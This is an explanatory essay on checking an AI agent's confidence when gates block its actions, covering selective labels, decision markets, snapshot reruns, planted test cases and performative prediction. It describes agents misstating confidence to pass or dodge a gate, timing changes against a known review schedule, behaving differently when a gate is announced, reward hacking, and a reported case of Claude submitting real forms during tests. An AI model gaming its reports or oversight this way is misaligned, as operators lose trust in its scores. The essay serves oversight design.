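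Reviewers of an agent's changes could do the same. Suppose the program picks 30 blocked changes, but reviewers agree to run only the 16 that worry them least, and 10 succeed. If the company treats those 16 as a random sample, it estimates the agent's overall success rate at 0.82, so a confidence of 0.8 looks slightly cautious. If it instead counts the other 14 as unknown, the rate could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.87, before allowing for chance.

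Exploration loses little when a random decision is not much worse than the usual one. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions at random for nine months lowered the average score per decision by about 0.5%, which implies that a random decision was only 6% or 7% worse than the usual choice. Both figures refer to the benchmark's score, not the full effect on cash collected. In the running example, by contrast, each exception loses 5 units on average when a failure loses 9, while blocking the change would have lost nothing.

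### Learning when only accepted cases give feedback

A company may want to improve its gate as well as check the agent's confidence. When the gate wrongly approves a change, the company can learn from the failure, but nothing in the log shows when the gate wrongly blocks one. Learning theorists call one version of this problem apple tasting, because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to taste it.

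*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank that makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank lends only to applicants above a starting credit score threshold, then trains a model on the results. When that threshold is 650 or more, on a scale from 300 to 820, the rules it learns are essentially useless, even with 10,000 simulated applicants each time. The paper also proves that if a bank starts out too strict, and its updates never extend approval to people it previously rejected, it can't reach the best rule however often it retrains.

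They propose an "exploring" policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval, and they weight the results by inverse propensity. The policy can approve everyone predicted to repay and randomise only among the rest, just as the company in the example runs some blocked changes at random but never blocks approved ones at random. Kilbertus and colleagues say a fixed schedule, such as approving every tenth case, would also work. This is riskier with an agent, because anyone who worked out the schedule, including the agent, could time a change to get through.

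How long an operator should keep running some blocked actions depends on how much it values later rewards. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a simplified setting in which no features distinguish one case from another. It finds that a decision-maker who maximises long-run average reward should always keep some chance of accepting. A permanent mistake would lower that average forever, while the losses from occasional checks can become negligible. If later rewards count for less, it can be better to stop accepting after enough failures. An operator who replaces the agent's model every few months is closer to the setting where later rewards count for less, because what it learns about one model from these runs may not hold for the next.

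### Forecasts that decide which action runs

Random exceptions also affect an agent's incentive to state its true probability. Under the Brier score, an agent gets its best expected score by doing so when every forecast gets a label, but a gate that uses the forecast to decide which actions run also determines which forecasts get scored.

Suppose the gate runs changes only when the agent reports a confidence of at least 0.9. The company trains the agent with a reward of one minus the Brier score for each change that runs and zero for each blocked one. If a change has a 50% chance of success, an honest report of 0.5 gets it blocked, and the reward is zero. Reporting 0.9 gets the change run, and the average reward is 0.59. If the company instead gives a penalty equal to the Brier score for changes that run and no penalty for blocked ones, the agent can do better by understating its confidence.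 For a change with a 95% chance of success, an honest report leads to an average penalty of 0.0475, while a report of 0.5 gets the change blocked and avoids the penalty.

Economists know this problem from decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each possible action and a decision-maker then picks an action. Robin Hanson, who proposed these markets in 1999, suggested cancelling all bets on the actions not chosen. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this can reward lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. Each expert's pay depends on how much they improve on the previous forecast.

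| | Current forecast of profit | Last expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the last expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not changed the wind forecast. If the expert instead says that wind has no chance and gives an honest 1/3 for solar, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. The expert collects an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, and nobody tests the lie about wind.

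Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that no scoring formula can fix this in such a market if some action has no chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an action that will never be chosen, both expect the same score from any given forecast, so the same forecast is best for both. That forecast can't be honest for both, because their beliefs differ. With a single expert, there are rare exceptions.

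The remedy is to give every action some chance of being taken and divide the score by the probability of the action that was taken. Each forecast then has the same expected score as if somebody had tested every action. For the agent above, suppose the company runs one in ten of the changes below 0.9 and multiplies the reward for those by ten. Stating an honest 0.5 now earns 0.1 × 10 × 0.75 = 0.75 on average, while claiming 0.9 still earns 0.59.

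The chance of running a blocked action can be small. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that a random rule can come close to always picking the best action. But at a probability of 0.01, the company has to multiply the rare scores by 100, which makes training noisy, just as small propensities make estimates noisy. The company also has to run the blocked actions that are randomly selected. If it announces a 1% chance but cancels every exception, forecasts for blocked actions go unscored again.

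Advisers' uncertainty about the decision can sometimes replace deliberate randomness. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers advisers who report on borrowers without seeing one another's reports. None of them can be sure which decision will follow, so under certain conditions a fixed decision rule still gives them strict incentives for honesty. An agent that has learned a gate's threshold lacks that uncertainty. Chen, Kash and colleagues show how to reward a single expert for recommending the best action. Their method needs no random choice, but a recommendation gives the company no probability to calibrate.

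Reweighting also assumes that the agent cannot influence its own label. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses language models that compete for work such as migrating a production system. Their reports should influence which model gets the job, but their pay should depend on evidence from other sources, such as hidden tests or later audits. If a judge model reads the winner's account before grading the work, a persuasive account can raise the grade, and random exceptions do not prevent that.

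### Actions nobody should run as a test

Kilbertus and colleagues call it unacceptable to release defendants by a coin flip. For some of an agent's actions, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records, even a 1% chance of running them is too high. Their propensity has to be zero, so there is no overlap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact answers only under strict overlap and labels missing at random, and partial answers otherwise.

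An operator can still sample by severity. Suppose the company sorts the 300 blocked changes before any draw takes place.

| Kind of change | Blocked | Chance of running | Ran | Succeeded | Estimated successes if all had run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 18 | 90 |
| Costly to reverse | 80 | 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Irreversible | 20 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 to 20 |

The agent's overall success rate is then between 0.74 and 0.76, give or take about 0.04 for chance. Leaving out the irreversible changes adds only two percentage points of uncertainty, because there are few of them.

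The gap is very large when measured in harm. If an irreversible failure does 1,000 units of harm, running all 20 of these changes could gain 20 units or lose 20,000. The agent's confidence of 0.8 could be right for changes overall but badly wrong for these, and the sample would not show it. The other two rows are of little help, because changes that are hard to undo may also fail for different reasons.

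For changes the company is willing to test, it can choose the rates to get the most precision for a given amount of harm. If outcomes are about equally variable, the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the expected harm per run, so a kind of change that does four times the harm should run half as often. This formula never gives a rate of zero, so the company has to decide separately which actions are off limits.

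Sorting by severity can also go wrong. If two of the irreversible changes are put in the top row by mistake, there is about a 36% chance that at least one of them runs. If reviewers could move a change into the bottom row after seeing the draw, they would remove the exceptions that worry them most, and the sample would no longer be random.

Even where the company can accept the risk, a small sample provides little information about how often rare disasters happen. If 30 runs produce no disasters, the true rate could still be almost 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 runs without a disaster.

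## Rerunning blocked actions in saved copies and simulations

A lender can find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid only by lending the money. A company that runs a software agent can instead save the state of its systems just before an action, load that state into a separate copy, and run the blocked action there. If the action wipes a customer database, only the copy loses its data. In the running example, the company could run all 300 blocked changes in copies, including the 20 irreversible ones that were too dangerous to run as random exceptions. If 120 succeed, the agent's success rate is 0.75, and the test has caused no failures in the live system. The method works only if each change does in the copy what it would have done in the live system.

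A snapshot, or saved state, has to include the agent's conversation and remaining step budget, as well as files, databases and running programs. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agents' state, restores files, processes and the affected state of remote services, but leaves the agent's memory of its failed attempts intact. That memory helps an agent recover from a mistake, but in a test of what would have happened, it would give the agent information it couldn't have had at the time.

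Snapshots can add little delay. *DeltaBox* (2026) restores an agent's sandbox, the closed environment in which it works, in a few milliseconds and saves each state while the agent waits for its language model to reply.

### Branches from one snapshot

A tester can start two copies from the same snapshot and change a single action in one of them. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes this for a physics simulator, where the two copies share a past, so any consistent difference between them comes from the changed action.

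Two branches of a language-model agent's run can differ even if nobody changes anything, because the agent's choices are partly random. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore runs the agent several times from the same step and reports a distribution of outcomes. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use this idea to benchmark whether one model can repair another's failure by replacing a single action. They restore the simulated back office of an online shop to its exact state before the chosen step, run the replacement, and let the original agent continue. They do this five times, then another five with the agent's original action as a placebo. If the replacement leads to success in four of five runs and the original in one of five, the repair scores 60 points. The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures.

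Before scoring any model, Canale and Soulis reran the agents' own actions in 143 recorded runs. They dropped 40 of these because the result differed from the recorded one in at least two of five reruns. The environment was deterministic, so this variation came from the agents. A single recorded success or failure can therefore depend heavily on chance. This matters little for a calibration check, since one rerun of each of the 300 blocked changes gives an unbiased estimate of their average success rate, but judging a particular change requires repeated runs.

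Some reruns will produce no usable result. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark that also tries alternative interventions at branch points, labels a run "indeterminate" if a tool or the environment breaks before the outcome is clear. A company should do the same, because a rerun that crashes when the copy runs out of memory is no evidence that the change would have failed live. If 15 of the 300 reruns were indeterminate, that would add 1.5 percentage points of uncertainty to the agent's success rate.

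### Replaying a log under a new gate

A company that wants to change its gate doesn't need to rerun every episode (one recorded run of the agent). *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies which logged episodes already show what a new gate would do. Replay means applying the new gate's rule to the recorded actions without executing anything. The first deviation is the first step at which the old and new gates decide differently.

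Suppose an agent makes four tool calls, a monitor gives them risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the old gate allows all four. A new gate that blocks scores above 0.94 first differs from the old one at the third call. Zhao and colleagues sort episodes into three cases.

| Case | What the new gate does | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Makes the same decision at every step | The log |
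| Stop | Ends the episode at the first deviation | The log up to that point, plus a value the company declares for stopping |
| Continue | Refuses the call and lets the agent try something else | Similar logged cases, reruns from a snapshot, or bounds |

The declared value is an assumption about the consequences of stopping a task. Zhao and colleagues count a stopped task as a failure that causes no further harm. In one set of 1,000 episodes, this gave a harm rate of 0.039, but the gate had stopped 372 episodes before any harm occurred. If 16% of those later led to harm, perhaps because someone finished the job carelessly by hand, the rate would be about 0.10.

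The continuing cases are difficult because a log from a gate that never refuses anything can't show how the agent responds to a refusal. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that two systems with identical ungated behaviour can differ once a gate blocks an action, since one may stop safely while the other proposes a new violation. For example, two agents might each make the same harmful change in 100 of 1,000 sessions. When a gate refuses that change, one agent reports that it can't finish, and the other makes a different, equally harmful change. Their ungated logs are the same, but the gate prevents 100 harmful sessions with the first agent and none with the second.

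Zhao and colleagues tested their method on 7,200 episodes in which an agent worked through command-line tasks in a sandbox. They defined harm as breaking any of four rules, such as a ban on using the network. They considered two gates that refuse risky calls and allow two retries; gate 2 is stricter. They reran only the episodes in which a gate would have refused a call, starting from snapshots taken just before that call. They fixed their predictions before looking at live tests of both gates.

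| Harm rate | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds from the log alone | 0.244–0.345 | 0.100–0.451 |
| Log plus reruns | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Live test | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Shortcut: ignore the gate | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Shortcut: treat each refusal as a stop | 0.245 | 0.100 |
| Shortcut: delete refused calls, keep the rest | 0.311 | 0.190 |

These are worst-case bounds of the kind Manski introduced. The lower bound is the result if the agent does nothing more after a refusal, and the upper bound is the result if it breaks a rule whenever it has a step left.

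For gate 2, the old and new gates agreed in 4,271 episodes, of which 387 were harmful. In another 92, the first refusal came at the last step, and 23 of those had already caused harm. Zhao and colleagues reran the other 2,837 and counted 730 harmful ones. The estimated share of harmful episodes is (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 0.158.

They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show with 95% confidence that harm was at most 0.25 and task success at least 0.37. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the reruns, gate 2 passed and gate 1 did not, and the live tests led to the same decisions. If they had treated each refusal as a stop and taken the resulting figures at face value, they would have approved gate 1 and rejected gate 2.

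The reruns took 15% of the agent calls that the two live tests used, and about half as many as a smaller live test that would usually have reached the same decisions. These comparisons leave out the calls needed to create the original log. If a company had to create the log just for this purpose, the smaller live test would take less than half as many calls as the log and reruns combined.

The company in the running example has the opposite kind of log. Its reviewers blocked 300 changes, and it wants to know what would have happened if those changes had gone ahead. Each blocked change is therefore a continuing case, and the company needs a snapshot from just before each one.

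### When the log has to show harm

A log that records only whether an episode caused harm cannot show whether a gate that stops episodes would have prevented that harm. In the four-call example, the gate would have acted too late to prevent harm at the second call but in time to prevent harm at the fourth. The two episodes look identical in such a log, and collecting more episodes does not help.

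In one log of 300 episodes, Zhao and colleagues could show with 95% confidence that harm under a stopping gate was at most 0.064 if they knew when each harm occurred. Without the timing, they had to count every harm that might have come before the stop, and the upper bound rose to 0.159. A company that intended to approve gates with at most 10% harm would have rejected this one because the log didn't record when harms occurred. The timing can sometimes be worked out later. In a simulated airline booking system, Zhao and colleagues recovered it for all 1,200 episodes by running their automatic checker over the logged calls.

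Checking an agent's confidence in each action requires a record of which action caused a failure. Otherwise, when a task fails after 12 changes, a company can't tell whether a change with a confidence of 0.8 caused the failure or came after the damage.

### Why an old log says little about a new model

Zhao and colleagues also tried to replay logged episodes with a new model in place of the original. The original model reproduced all 99 episodes, but the new one reproduced none, even with the same inputs and random seeds. The original model reproduced only one after a change to the numerical precision of its calculations, and two after a change to the low-level code that performs them.

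An episode matches only if the model gives the same output at every step. Even a small numerical difference can change one word, which changes the next command and then everything the agent reads afterwards. Replay results therefore can't show whether the new model is more harmful or less capable. A company that replaces its agent's model needs new runs to check the new model's confidence.

Simulated runs can still start from real situations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older model, cut them off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared these rates with those after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction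 correctly 84% of the time.

### Restoration error

Restoration error is the difference between how a run behaves after someone restores it from a snapshot and how it would have behaved live. Zhao and colleagues show that

error in the estimated rate ≤ γ × m

where m is the share of episodes that need a rerun and γ is the largest gap between the restored and live probabilities of any outcome. In the running example m is 0.3. If the copies make a blocked change up to 10 percentage points more or less likely to succeed, the estimate of 0.75 could be off by 3 points, and 0.8 is still too high. The agent's 0.8 could be right only if γ were about 17 points or more. Rerunning each change a hundred times would not reduce this error, because every run would start from the same flawed copy.

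Zhao and colleagues checked that the files in each restored sandbox matched the original. In an early version of their test, all ten attempts to restore a state from partway through an episode failed this check. In the two-gate test, all 3,961 restorations passed. But the check covered only files, and live harm was 0.001 to 0.008 higher than predicted in all four of their comparisons of this kind. Errors at different steps can also cancel out, so a close match on average doesn't prove that each copy was faithful.

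Rerunning a task in a clean environment can give a much less accurate result than rerunning it from an imperfect snapshot. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a second agent took over a workspace from a first one and broke the rules in 11.5% of runs. It broke them in about 12% of runs when it started from a snapshot of the first agent's work, and in 17.8% when it started the same tasks in a fresh workspace.

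Williams and colleagues measured the error caused by the simulated environment separately from the error caused by using an older model's conversations. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, then compared the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in actual use. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any systematic gap had to come from the test environment. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the goals set in training. The simulated rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. They say that tools whose results depend on outside state are especially hard to simulate.

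### Planted cases

Testers can also get a label without running a dangerous action by writing the action themselves. They decide in advance whether it is safe, then insert it into the stream of actions that a gate reviews. An action inserted this way is called a planted case.

Anthropic used this method in an experiment where 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They caught only six commands that Claude Code's classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An evaluation that plants every case early in a session will therefore overestimate how much reviewers catch.

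A company can use planted cases to estimate the agent's success rate as well as to measure the gate. In the running example, 70 bad changes got past the reviewers. Suppose the company plants 100 bad changes and the reviewers block 72. If they catch real bad changes equally often, the 70 that got through are 28% of all the bad changes the agent proposed. The agent then proposed 70 / 0.28 = 250 bad changes, and its success rate is 0.75.

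This estimate could easily be wrong. If the planted changes are a little too obvious and the reviewers block 80 of them, the total rises to 350 and the estimated success rate falls to 0.65. Even if the planted changes are perfectly realistic, using 100 of them leaves a 95% range of about 0.64 to 0.81 from chance alone, so the company still couldn't tell whether 0.8 was too high.

Some evidence suggests that planted cases are easier than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, compared with 17% of the 52 real dangerous actions. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so the gap may have little to do with realism. But in most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger and wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean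 up" some work without meaning that it could overwrite the shared history. A planted command that is clearly dangerous and that nobody asked for doesn't test how well the classifier identifies what a user has agreed to.

A planted set also needs safe actions that look risky, or a gate that blocks everything will get a perfect score. Asif and colleagues pair forbidden cases with closely matched permitted ones. To make the set more realistic, a company could plant changes that caused real failures, although this leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

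### Customers, markets and outside services

A copy of a company's database doesn't include its customers, so if an agent sends a refund offer in the copy, the customer's reply has to be simulated. Developers usually use another language model for this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or unclear, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. It also found that the choice of simulator alone could shift an agent's success rate by 9 percentage points, which is larger than the error in a stated confidence of 0.8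 that should be 0.75.

Replaying recorded market prices has a similar problem, because they don't respond to the agent's own trades. This hardly matters for a small order, but a large one might have moved the price enough to turn a profit into a loss.

Outside services often can't be copied either, so testers replace them with programs that return plausible answers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service simulation that runs 100 conversations in under ten minutes and catches many faulty tool calls. The simulation replaces every tool that changes something with a stand-in, so it can't test side effects, delays or how the real systems store data. An agent could pass even if it sends refund requests in a format the payment provider would reject.

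If the real service stays connected, the test is no longer running on a copy. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool that replays an agent's recorded calls up to a chosen point and then runs the rest live, comes with a warning to point destructive tools at a sandbox. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms on websites during tests and internal use, and the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). One of the submissions was a false tip to US police about an unsolved murder (Euronews, 2026, *Claude AI sent US police a false murder tip, authorities say*).

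A company can still rerun blocked actions in the systems it can copy and use bounds for the rest. Suppose 240 of the 300 blocked changes affect only internal systems, and 110 of those succeed in copies. The other 60 involve customers or a payment provider. The agent's overall success rate is between 0.74 and 0.80, so 0.8 is right only if all 60 would have worked. If some of the 60 are easy to reverse, the company can run a random sample of those live and use propensity weights.

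### Agents that behave differently in a test

Even a perfect copy of the environment would give misleading results if the agent treated it differently from the real one. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks twice with a stopping gate, once without mentioning the gate in the agent's instructions and once mentioning it. The gate stopped 153 episodes when unannounced and 181 when announced, a difference of about 7 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 12). Harm occurred in 10 episodes in each run. They can't tell whether the agent was reacting to the gate or just to longer instructions, but replaying the ordinary log would have given the wrong stopping rate either way.

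Using real material seems to make models less likely to suspect a test. When Williams and colleagues used real conversations, the models showed signs of suspicion about as often as in normal use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. This is encouraging for snapshots, which also preserve real work, though a simulated payment provider may be easier to recognise as part of a test than a reused conversation. A company can check the effect of a cue by running the same tasks with and without it, as Zhao and colleagues did, but only for cues it has thought of.

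## When the score changes the outcome

An agent's confidence can be hard to check even when a company records the true outcome of every change the agent proposes. People and programs act on the confidence score, so the score partly determines the recorded outcome.

Seeing a score can strongly influence decisions. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* reports a randomised trial in which emergency dispatchers prioritised the patient with the highest risk score 54% of the time when they could not see the scores and 81% when they could.

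Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank thinks an applicant may default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This prediction is self-fulfilling. A self-defeating prediction makes itself less accurate, as when a low confidence score leads someone to fix a bug. People often want predictions to have this effect, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says about questions on future risks.

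Let f(c) be the success rate of an agent's actions when it reports a confidence of c. If nobody acts on the score, f(c) is the same for every c, and the agent only has to report that number. If people do act on the score, the report can change the success rate, and it is calibrated only when f(c) = c.

Perdomo and colleagues define the same idea for whole models. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better predict the outcomes that result from using it, so retraining on those outcomes leaves it unchanged. A stable model is not necessarily performatively optimal, which means having the lowest error when each model is judged on the outcomes its own use would cause.

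### A case with no calibrated answer

The database changes in the earlier example succeed 50% of the time if they run alone and 90% of the time after a repair. Suppose reviewers repair every change with a score below 0.6 and let the rest run alone. If the agent reports 0.5, reviewers repair the changes and 90% succeed. If it reports 0.9, the changes run alone and 50% succeed. No score can match the resulting success rate, because every score below 0.6 is too low and every score of 0.6 or above is too high.

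The cause is the sudden jump at 0.6. Suppose reviewers instead pick changes at random, and repair a change with probability 1 − c. Then

f(c) = 0.9(1 − c) + 0.5c = 0.9 − 0.4c

and f(c) = c when c = 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that a matching report always exists if f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. With two outcomes this is easy to see, because f(c) can't be below c at 0 or above it at 1, so the two must meet somewhere.

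If the agent reports 0.64, the success rate is 64%, so the report matches the outcome. Reporting 0 would be more useful here, because reviewers would then repair everything and 90% would succeed.

The difficulty disappears if the score is the probability that a change would succeed without the reviewers' help, which is 50% whatever they do. But the company can then check the score only on changes that nobody repaired.

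### A case with two calibrated answers

Now suppose the company abandons every task with a score below 0.6 and records it as a failure. The other tasks go ahead, and 80% of them succeed. An agent that reports 0 for every task is perfectly calibrated, because the company abandons them all, and so is an agent that reports 0.8 for every task, because they all go ahead and 80% succeed.

| Report | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Value per task if a failure costs 1 | Value per task if a failure costs 9 |
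|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

The last two columns count a success as a gain of 1 and an abandoned task as zero. The company should prefer the report of 0.8 if a failure counts as a loss of 1, and the report of 0 if it counts as a loss of 9. Calibration error is zero in both cases, so it can't help the company choose. It compares each report only with the results that followed it, not with the results of the other report. If the agent always reports 0, its operator never sees a task succeed and has no sign that 80% of them would have. The Brier score still favours always reporting 0, even though no tasks get done, because the agent correctly predicts that each one will fail.

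More sophisticated checks have the same limit. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that look for stable models converge on the model with the highest error on the outcomes it causes.

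### Medical models that harm or help

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how a harmful model can look successful. In their hypothetical example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model of six-month survival and keeps treating only the patients with the best predictions, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the people it helped. The table adds some illustrative numbers.

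| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival before | Survival after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, still treated | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing, no longer treated | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If the two groups are the same size, the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the patients it ranked lower now die more often. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would think the model had improved.

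A calibration check would reveal the gap between 40% and 20%, but might not prevent the harm. If the hospital responds by refitting the model, the prediction for fast-growing tumours falls to 20%. The model is then calibrated, and its low prediction seems to justify withholding treatment.

Helpful models also lose their calibration. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. One example is the score of 0.5 that looks 40 points too low in a log of repaired changes. They warn that refitting the model may not be the best response, and recommend including the interventions in it.

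van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for a simple setting in which either everyone or no one used to get the treatment. If a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to patients. Either the same people get the treatment as before, or the treatment has no effect on those whose care changed. An operator should therefore be wary of a vendor who advertises that a score stayed perfectly calibrated for final outcomes after reviewers began acting on it. With many kinds of change in one score band, though, gains and losses could cancel out, which can't happen in the simple setting.

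### Repeated recalibration

The usual fix for a miscalibrated agent is to replace its scores with the success rates in the log. If people act on the new scores, the success rates shift again. The table shows what happens in the examples above if the company replaces the scores after every batch of changes.

| Rule | First report | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair everything below 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
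| Repair with probability 1 − c | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Abandon everything below 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abandon everything below 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the company's results keep changing with the scores. Each time the company concludes from the log that the agent is reliable, reviewers stop making repairs and the success rate drops from 90% to 50%. In the last two rows, the first report determines whether the company ever finds out that the tasks are worth attempting.

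Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study this process for medical risk scores, where a higher score leads to more treatment. They show that repeated refitting may settle at a point where the scores predict their own effect, or may alternate between two values. Neither is generally best for patients. In their flu analogy, a high estimated risk persuades people to get vaccinated, the risk then looks low, and a model refitted to the new data could suggest that nobody needs the vaccine.

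Whether repeated refitting settles on a stable score depends on how strongly people react to the score. With random repairs, each refit leaves the score 40% as far from 0.64 as it was before. But suppose the chance of a repair falls from 1 to 0 as the score rises from 0.55 to 0.65. Reporting 0.62 then produces a result of 0.62, but an agent that starts at 0.63 moves to 0.58, 0.78, 0.50 and 0.90, and then keeps alternating between 0.50 and 0.90. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if changes in the model affect outcomes weakly enough and the measure of error is well behaved.

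Retraining a model can also entrench a bad decision. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, but doctors only use a blood-oxygenating machine for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. When developers retrain the model on such deaths, it predicts even lower chances of survival for similar patients.

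### Rewarding an agent for its forecasts

An agent that learns how people react to its scores may have a reason to steer them. For an ordinary forecast, the expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), and the agent can't affect the second term. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast has no influence on the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. Without it, the expected score is

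(c − f(c))² + f(c)(1 − f(c))

and the agent can lower the second term by making the outcome more predictable.

With random repairs, this comes to 1.8c² − 2.2c + 0.9, which is lowest when c is about 0.61. The success rate is then about 66%, so the agent does best by understating its confidence by 4 points. Stating lower confidence leads to a few more repairs, which move the success rate further from 50% and make success easier to predict.

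Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen with any strictly proper score, even if exactly one report matches its own result. Under fairly mild conditions, the best report almost never matches unless it is 0 or 1. For the Brier score, they show that the gap is at most L × |c − 0.5|, where L is the most the success rate can change per unit change in the report. In the example, L is 0.4, so the limit is 0.4 × 0.11, or about 4 points, the same as the actual gap. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

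Their example of a bank run shows how much damage this could do. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes a run exactly as likely as predicted. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that makes a run unlikely. The AI can get an even better score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one 94.6% likely and lowers the expected score to 0.054.

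For events with two outcomes, a designer can make a score's best report as close to a matching one as they like, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and prove that every score with this guarantee has the same problem. Where several reports match, the score still favours either the highest or the lowest. For three or more outcomes, such as success, harmless failure and harmful failure, no such score exists.

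Whether the agent gains by steering people also depends on how developers train it. If they collect a batch of outcomes and then fit the reports to it, treating the outcomes as fixed, the agent gains nothing by steering. If this process settles, it settles on a matching report, and the starting point determines which one. If developers use reinforcement learning to reward the agent for its Brier score after reviewers have acted on its reports, they reward steering along with accuracy. Hathidara used a reward based on the Brier score, but in environments with no reviewers to steer.

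### Scoring cases in which nobody saw the score

One remedy is to hide the agent's confidence scores for a random sample of changes. The company records these scores but keeps them from reviewers and from any program that would act on them. Because the hidden scores can't affect what happens, the company can compare them with the outcomes as it would for an ordinary forecast.

The company also has to decide what happens to a change when its score is hidden. In the abandonment example, if tasks with hidden scores go ahead, 80% succeed, so the report of 0 is wrong. In the repair example, if changes with hidden scores run unaided, 50% succeed, and a report of 0.5 stays right however often the company refits. But if reviewers repair a random 30% of these changes out of habit, 62% succeed (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5). The success rate with scores hidden therefore depends on what people do without the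 score, and it measures unaided success only if they don't intervene.

The draw should come after the agent has stated its confidence, so that the agent can't answer differently in the hidden cases. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar rule for training, in which people label a random subset of cases that they choose only after the system has made its decisions.

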